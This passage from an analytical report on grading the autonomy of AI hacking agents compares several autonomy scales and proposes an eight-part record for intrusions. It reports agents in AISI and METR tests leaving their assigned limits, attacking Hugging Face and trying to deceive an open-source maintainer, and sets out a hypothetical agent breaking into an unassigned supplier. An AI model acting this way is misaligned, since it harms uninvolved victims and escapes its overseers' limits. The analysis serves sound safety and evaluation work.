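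AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes, including the agents' persistence and the lack of a specific instruction against using the internet in this way. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits. This error can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes broke the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task within them. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way that nobody wanted.

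The attempt on the open-source project is an odd case for any scale that counts human decisions, because the person whose approval the operation waited for was its intended victim. A grader should count only decisions on the attacking side. Otherwise, every attack that relies on deceiving someone would appear to be under human supervision.

### Assigned and self-chosen targets

AISI's agents worked without supervision in all 122 runs, so a scale based on human involvement would give every run the same level. Yet the agents stayed within the limits of the test in 112 of them. An agent can therefore act without supervision and not choose its own target, so a record of an intrusion needs a separate entry for whether the agent chose a target that nobody assigned.

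| Operation | Who chose the target | Human approval during the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | At each major escalation | A handful of successful intrusions |
| Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range | People | None | The Astra models took control in every completed run |
| Hugging Face | Agents | None | Agents broke in but didn't learn how to fool the scorer |
| AISI's most serious unsanctioned case | An agent | None | The maintainer refused the code |

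Skill varies independently of both properties. The Astra models on Zero Energy succeeded against strong defences without having to choose a victim, while the agent that chose an open-source project as its target failed against one careful maintainer.

An agent may choose its own target because its user left the choice to it or because it went beyond its assignment. If a criminal tells an agent to "make money", the agent has to pick a victim, but it is doing what its user wants. Being able to delegate that choice makes the agent more useful to an attacker. The agents at Hugging Face and AISI had an assigned target and went beyond it. An agent that does this can be dangerous even when its user doesn't want to attack anyone.

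Instructions help to tell the two apart. Woodward and Rogoyski's argument that OpenAI's models hadn't gone rogue rested partly on the models' instructions, and METR's findings weaken that part. The instructions clearly told agents to use only one specified flaw, and the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. AISI's case is less clear, because its agents were allowed to use the internet and had no explicit rule against deceiving people there.

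An agent can also exceed its assignment while a person is supervising it. Suppose the freight tester's agent proposes entering another company's machine, and she approves the request without reading it. Her approval would lower the agent's autonomy level on most scales, but the other company would still suffer a break-in that nobody intended.

Testing whether an agent stays within its assigned target requires a different kind of test from measuring how far it can get. For example, OpenAI checked whether GPT-6 Cyber left easily hacked services alone when they were outside its target. An agent can do well on both kinds of test by completing a whole intrusion unassisted without touching anything outside its assignment.

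### A catalogue without an entry for orchestration

Analysts often describe an intrusion by listing its techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by MITRE that numbers each technique so that different organisations can compare attacks. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic used the catalogue to describe the activity of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

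All 13,873 of their observations matched existing entries, but the version they used, v18, had no entries for an AI that runs a whole chain of attack steps, decides during the attack where to go next, or acts without human intervention. Two intrusions could therefore have identical lists of techniques even if people typed every command in one and an agent carried out the other on its own.

GTG-1002, for example, has 30 techniques on its list, compared with a median of 16. Several accounts that Anthropic considered low-risk had longer lists, yet the group received 100 out of 100 on Anthropic's risk score. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the way the group used an agent to link the techniques together.

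That explanation is plausible, but the score doesn't prove it. Anthropic's formula also gives points for the attackers' intent and skill and for the actual or potential damage. A state-sponsored group that broke into government agencies would probably have scored highly with much less automation. Claude also did part of the scoring. The study covers only accounts that Anthropic had caught and could describe in enough detail.

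The study does show how unusual GTG-1002 was. While 69% of the accounts used AI to develop attack tools or other capabilities, only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move through a network after breaking in. Most of the misuse Anthropic observed was preparation, which would put the AI near the bottom of a scale based on who carries out the attack. Attackers may have done the later phases by hand or with another company's model, so the figures can't show how their operations ended.

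A list of techniques leaves out information that an analyst needs to grade autonomy. This information matters less to many defenders, because stolen credentials can leave the same traces whether a person or an agent uses them, and the response may be the same too.

Guru and colleagues propose new categories that would cut across the existing ones and describe how an attacker links techniques and makes decisions. Anthropic is discussing the idea with MITRE. Deciding what evidence justifies an entry in the new categories will be the hard part. Anthropic could identify GTG-1002's approval steps because the group used its model, but a victim with only its own logs might have to guess whether anyone approved the attack.

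## One level or several measurements

Some schemes grade a tool, while others grade a request, a task or a model. They also measure different things, so two schemes can use the same number for very different arrangements.

| Scheme | What it measures | Levels | Lowest | Highest | Unit graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayoral-Vilches's tick table | Security tasks the AI performs | 6 | 0, no tools | 5, autonomous | Tool |
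| Linder and colleagues' contribution scale | Share of an attack's work that the model takes over | 4 | None or almost none | Full or near-full automation | Request |
| Feng and colleagues' roles | Role left to the user | 5 | 1, operator | 5, observer | Agent, as designed |
| Shahriar and colleagues' survey | Authority that designers give a system | 4 | 0, recommends | 3, does the whole task with little or no help | Published system |
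| MITRE's OCCULT | How people use a model | 3, not a strict order | Knowledge assistant | Autonomous use | Use of a model |
| Ee and colleagues' HACCA | Independence and skill together | 1 threshold | None | Matches a top criminal group | AI system |
| OpenAI's cyber levels | Danger a model adds through uplift or automation | 2 | High | Critical | Model with its tools |
| AISI's skill grades | Experience a person would need for a task | 4 | Technical non-expert | Expert | Test task |

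### Four operations on eight schemes

Four versions of the freight job show how the schemes differ in use:

- **Code request:** the tester finds a flaw, asks a chat model for a program that exploits it, and runs the program herself.
- **Approved steps:** an agent proposes every step and waits for her approval each time.
- **Named target:** she names the freight company and goes home, and the agent has the customer file by morning.
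- **Unassigned target:** she gives the same instruction, but the agent breaks into one of the company's suppliers, which nobody had mentioned, without asking anyone.

A question mark in the table means that the scheme gives no clear answer.

| Scheme | Code request | Approved steps | Named target | Unassigned target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayoral-Vilches | 2 | ? (3 at most) | 3 | 3 |
| Linder and colleagues | Meaningful | ? (meaningful or full) | Full | ? (nobody requested it) |
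| Feng and colleagues | 1 | ? (1 or 4) | 5 | 5 |
| Shahriar and colleagues | ? (0 or 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| OCCULT | Knowledge assistant | ? (no matching use) | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| HACCA | Not met | Not met | ? (depends on skill) | ? (depends on skill) |
| OpenAI | ? (depends on scale) | ? (depends on scale) | ? (depends on defences) | ? (not covered) |
| AISI | ? (depends on the task) | ? (depends on the task) | ? (depends on the task) | ? (depends on the task) |

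Half of the 32 cells have a question mark. Eight of these are in the rows for OpenAI, which grades what a model can do, and AISI, which grades how hard a task is. A single operation is weak evidence about either, so these eight question marks don't indicate a flaw in the schemes.

Six of the eight schemes don't clearly place an agent that needs approval at every step, although a cautious company would probably ask for one. Feng and colleagues name their Level 4 after an approver, but that approver steps in only occasionally. Their description of Level 1 includes agents that suggest actions and carry them out only after the user approves. An agent that needs approval at every step therefore fits the name of Level 4 but the description of Level 1.

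None of the schemes clearly distinguishes the operation the tester ordered from the break-in nobody wanted, and four give both the same grade.

"Level 3" means different things in different schemes, so a buyer can't tell from the number alone whether a product needs a full-time operator or none. At step three of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer only narrows the options for a person. At Level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent does the work and consults its user, who can pause it and request changes. Mayoral-Vilches's Level 3 tools run an attack but need a person when something unexpected happens, while Shahriar and colleagues' Level 3 systems need little or no help. OpenAI's Tier 3 is its most dangerous category.

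### The case against a single level

Better definitions would resolve some of the uncertainty, but some critics think the whole idea of levels is mistaken. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US Department of Defense abandon "levels of autonomy". The board advises the secretary of defense, and its task force was writing about drones and other unmanned vehicles.

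The main objection to assigning a single level is that a mission consists of many functions, some simultaneous, and people and computers can divide each one differently. A drone might steer itself while a person decides where to point its camera. It is then at two levels at once, and both can change a minute later. According to the Defense Science Board, Sheridan's levels provided a vocabulary for describing how a person and a computer interact at a given moment, and later users wrongly treated them as a scale that gives a whole vehicle one level.

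In the freight job, the division would change when the tester went to bed and left the agent to decide which servers to enter. A single level for the night would have to describe the busiest hour, the most important decision or an average, and most scales don't specify which.

The task force also argued that autonomy levels draw attention to the machine and away from the people around it. It reported that 170 people often supported a single combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft, because commanders kept asking for more than the system's designers had planned for. A high autonomy level for the aircraft would have been a poor guide to how many people the patrol needed.

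Instead of assigning levels, the Defense Science Board proposed asking three questions about a system: which decisions it takes over from the operator, the team leader and the commander; how this division changes during the mission; and what the designers gave up in return, such as the ability to cope with surprises. In a hacking operation, choosing the victim resembles a commander's decision, while choosing the next command resembles an operator's. An agent could choose every command without having any say in who the victim is.

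Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, add that "autonomy" combines two properties. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. Engineers let NASA's early Mars rovers do less by themselves than the rovers were capable of, because a mistake would have been so expensive. The article's term for the opposite case, a machine with more freedom than ability, is over-trust. These properties are close to the skill and independence that the HACCA definition combines.

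If autonomy has two parts, there may be no single way to order its levels. Bradshaw and colleagues write that levels "aren't consistently ordinal", meaning that it isn't always clear which of two actions belongs higher on the scale. Suppose one agent chooses its own victims but asks permission before entering each machine, while another attacks only the victim it was given but never asks permission. Each is more independent than the other in one respect. Ranking them requires deciding whether choosing victims matters more than skipping approvals, and a numbered scale includes that decision without showing it.

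The agreement between the two critiques is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 2013 article responds to the 2012 report and quotes it at length. Neither reports an experiment comparing projects that used levels with projects that didn't. Both are also mainly about design, so several of the article's other criticisms, such as that levels give designers too little guidance, hardly matter to someone grading an intruder's agent.

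The board also told commanders that people supervise all autonomous systems to some degree. That reasonably described military drones in 2012, but it doesn't fit the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whose developer didn't know about the attack for a week. The objection about functions and moments doesn't depend on this claim, and it applies to hacking at least as well as to drones.

### Why rules still need lines

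The best reply to the critics is that many decisions have only two outcomes. A developer either releases a model or holds it back, and a regulator either requires a licence or doesn't. When OpenAI decided that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, its staff had to know that day which work to stop. They could tell from the one-word level, but they might have argued about what a long profile of the model's abilities implied.

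Levels also help people who will never read a test report. *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, a page of teaching material on robotics, describes the driving levels as a shorthand for communicating expectations and a subject of regulatory and legal battles. *Autonomy levels*, from the same site, notes that different regulations might apply at different levels. These short remarks are not evidence that levels work well. Legal battles over the levels suggest that their meaning is unclear, but the levels still give the parties common terms for their dispute.

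A company director also can't act on a warning with a dozen qualifications. Saying "AI can now break into a company like yours without a hacker's help" might get a budget approved, even if a specialist would want to know about the router.

This reply justifies drawing lines, but a line doesn't have to be a level on a general scale. "Stop the test if the agent touches a system that nobody assigned" is easy to remember and apply, and it depends on one measurement. "Get a second person's approval before the agent deletes anything" is equally simple. A single level is useful when a rule depends on a combination of properties, and whoever writes the rule should then state that combination.

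The critics object to using one number to cover human approval, planning, skill and the choice of target. Ranking systems only by how much human approval they need, from every step to none, causes little trouble. The two main alternatives to a single level both keep ordered steps, but apply them to one thing at a time.

### ALFUS and its three scores

In 2003, a group sponsored by the US standards agency NIST began work on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). By the time NIST published the first full version in 2007, the group had replaced "levels of autonomy" as its central concept with "contextual autonomous capability". Its reason was roughly that a machine's independence means little unless one knows how hard the job is and where the machine does it. A washing machine, for example, needs no help during a wash, but nobody would call it highly autonomous.

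ALFUS therefore scores three things separately. NIST's measures are for physical machines, but most have a counterpart in hacking.

| Score | Some of NIST's measures | Counterpart in an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | Number of subtasks, coordination, replanning | Phases, cooperation between agents, changes of route |
| Environmental complexity | Share of possible moves that work, changes in the surroundings, enemy action | Dead ends, changes to the network, defenders' responses |
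| Human independence | Human time as a share of mission time, who makes the plan, how detailed the orders are | Time spent on approvals, expert plans, hints |

One measure of the environment is the number of moves a machine could make divided by the number that would serve its purpose. In an open field every direction works, so the ratio is 1. If the freight agent can reach 50 computers and only two of them lead towards the records, the ratio is 25. If none do, it is infinite. NIST points out that the ratio alone isn't enough, because a vehicle's only option may be a very narrow bridge. Similarly, a network may have one obvious route that takes an expert to use.

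To score a whole mission, a grader divides it into tasks, scores the smallest ones, and combines the results using weights for their importance. NIST's example has a task with scores of 6 and 8 and weights of 1 and 1.2:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

The formula divides by the number of scores rather than by the sum of the weights. Two scores of 10 would therefore produce 11, which is above the maximum on a ten-point scale. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 2.2, would fix this and change the example's result to about 7.1. NIST listed whether weights should add up to a fixed total among its unsolved problems.

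Averages can also mislead when scoring attacks, because one phase often depends on another. Suppose an agent scores 10 for reconnaissance, 0 for gaining access, 10 for moving through the network and 10 for taking data. Its average is 7.5, but it never gets into the company. NIST suggests using the lowest score where one ability limits another. The lowest score is usually the better summary for an intrusion that has to succeed from start to finish.

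All three scores could be combined into one number, but the group, which had set out to define levels, generally thought this would be too simple to convey much about autonomy. The Defense Science Board reached the same conclusion five years later.

The ALFUS group found that the framework's three scores overlap, since the difficulty of a mission depends partly on where it happens. It couldn't agree on whether a mission becomes simpler when a person helps, and several measures had no scale yet. The framework also covers only powered machines that act on the physical world, so a hacking agent is formally outside it. Despite these problems, the separation into three scores is worth borrowing, because it would show that an agent which finished "The Last Ones" and one which finished Zero Energy were equally independent but faced very different environments.

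### A level for each class of action

The Security Autonomy Matrix, a 2026 template for companies that use AI agents in their own security work, divides autonomy by action instead. It has five levels:

- **L0:** a person does the work.
- **L1:** the AI drafts and a person acts.
- **L2:** the AI acts after a person approves each action.
- **L3:** the AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions.
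- **L4:** the AI acts alone and a person checks afterwards.

A manager sets the agent's level separately for each of five classes of action: reading data, making changes the AI can undo, sending messages outside the team, spending resources, and deleting. An agent that removes fraudulent emails might read every mailbox at L4 but delete messages only at L2. The classes differ in how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it.

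Each row of the matrix covers one job and lists the person who answers for the AI, the point at which someone can approve or undo its actions, the harm that could still happen, and the events or date that reopen the decision. This meets much of the Defense Science Board's objection, because one agent can have several levels at once. Approval at every step, which most of the older schemes did not grade clearly, is L2 for every class.

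Nearly all of this applies to an authorised test. The freight company could let the agent read at L4, change settings at L2 and delete nothing. The tester would know which requests to expect before she started, and the company would know whom to call.

The classes need more work before they can be applied to a real attack. The matrix ranks reading as the safest class because a wrong read changes nothing, with the caveat that broad access can expose sensitive data. In espionage, however, reading the data is the attack, and deletion, the most worrying class for a defender, may never occur. Someone using the matrix to assess a threat would have to judge how much each class harms the victim.

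The matrix also has no class for entering a new system. It covers changes to things the AI already has authority over, and an intruder has no such authority. Breaking into the records server would have to be classed as a change, like editing a support ticket. A version for attacks would need at least two more classes, one for choosing a target and one for entering a system.

The larger difference is that the matrix records permission in advance, while a person grading an attack wants to know what happened. A criminal has no reason to name an accountable person or set an expiry date. But a grader needs a written permission to recognise that an agent exceeded its assignment. If the freight company's matrix permits the agent to enter only the company's own machines, the agent had no permission for the break-in at the supplier. The older scales have no such baseline, so a grader can't use them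 to tell the two operations apart.

### A record in eight parts

A grader could also record the parts separately instead of assigning an overall level. Lassiter and Bent do something similar for agents in general, describing them on five dimensions, one of which is autonomy. Another is whether an agent keeps its memory, context and aims consistent over time, which matters a great deal in an operation that lasts all night.

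For hacking, eight parts of autonomy cover most of what the existing schemes measure. The table applies them to the operation with the unassigned target, and some of the details are invented. The last column shows what the supplier could learn from its own logs.

| Part | Entry in the record | What the supplier could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A person asked for the freight company's customer file | Nothing |
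| Target choice | The agent chose the supplier, against its instructions | Nothing |
| Planning | The agent made the plan, and the harness contained none | Nothing certain |
| Execution | The agent carried out every phase | The actions, but not who took them |
| Approval | None; the tester could have stopped the agent but was asleep | Nothing |
| Recovery | The agent got past two failures without help | The failures, but not who solved them |
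| Conditions | Patched systems, nobody monitoring, standard hacking tools | Its own defences, but not all the tools |
| Reliability | In 1 of 10 runs the agent left its assignment, and it broke in that time | One break-in |

The most important fact about the operation is that the agent attacked a company nobody had chosen, and it has its own line in the record.

Readers with different purposes can also use different lines. The tester's employer would look at approval and find that she was asleep. A developer would look at target choice, and would probably stop using the agent until they understood what had happened. A government worried about criminals would care more about execution, recovery and conditions, because a criminal might have pointed the agent at the supplier on purpose. Anyone who still wants a level can work one out from the lines. With no approvals and no help, the agent is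 at Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale and Level 3 on Shahriar and colleagues' scale.

A change in the operation also doesn't have to change every line. If the tester had approved every step without reading it, the approval line would be different but the target line would stay the same.

The record's main drawback is that nobody can use it to rank all agents in a single order. If each of the eight parts had only three possible grades, there would be 3⁸, or 6,561, different records. Some would be clearly worse than others, but many pairs would resemble the two agents described earlier, each more independent than the other in one respect. A chart of progress from year to year would need eight lines, and news reports would show only one of them.

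It also takes more work to fill in. Ten runs are enough to discover that an agent sometimes strays from its assignment, but not to estimate how often. If it does so in one run out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A developer who wanted a useful figure would have to repeat the test hundreds of times, and do so again for each new version of the model or the harness.

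Graders would also have more to disagree about with more parts, and Cihon and colleagues' raters already had trouble with five. They might disagree about whether the agent's change of target belongs under target choice or planning, or whether a written hint counts as approval, planning or neither. The record would need published rulings on such cases, like SAE's.

For real intrusions, much of the record would stay blank. The supplier could say almost nothing about goal, target choice, planning or approval, and could only partly fill in four other lines. The nearly blank lines cover who made the decisions, which is what most people want to learn from an autonomy level. Leaving them blank at least shows that the information is missing. An analyst who had to choose a single level for the same intrusion would have to guess who made those decisions, and readers couldn't tell from the number which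 parts were guesses.

Rule-makers can still use a record like this if they choose which lines matter. A developer might require an agent to run in isolation if it leaves its assignment in any test run, whatever the other lines contain. A regulator might require a licence for an agent that breaks into monitored networks in at least half of its runs without anyone giving it a plan, approving its actions or rescuing it. Both rules are longer than "Level 4", but two people with the same record could check whether either rule applies to an agent.
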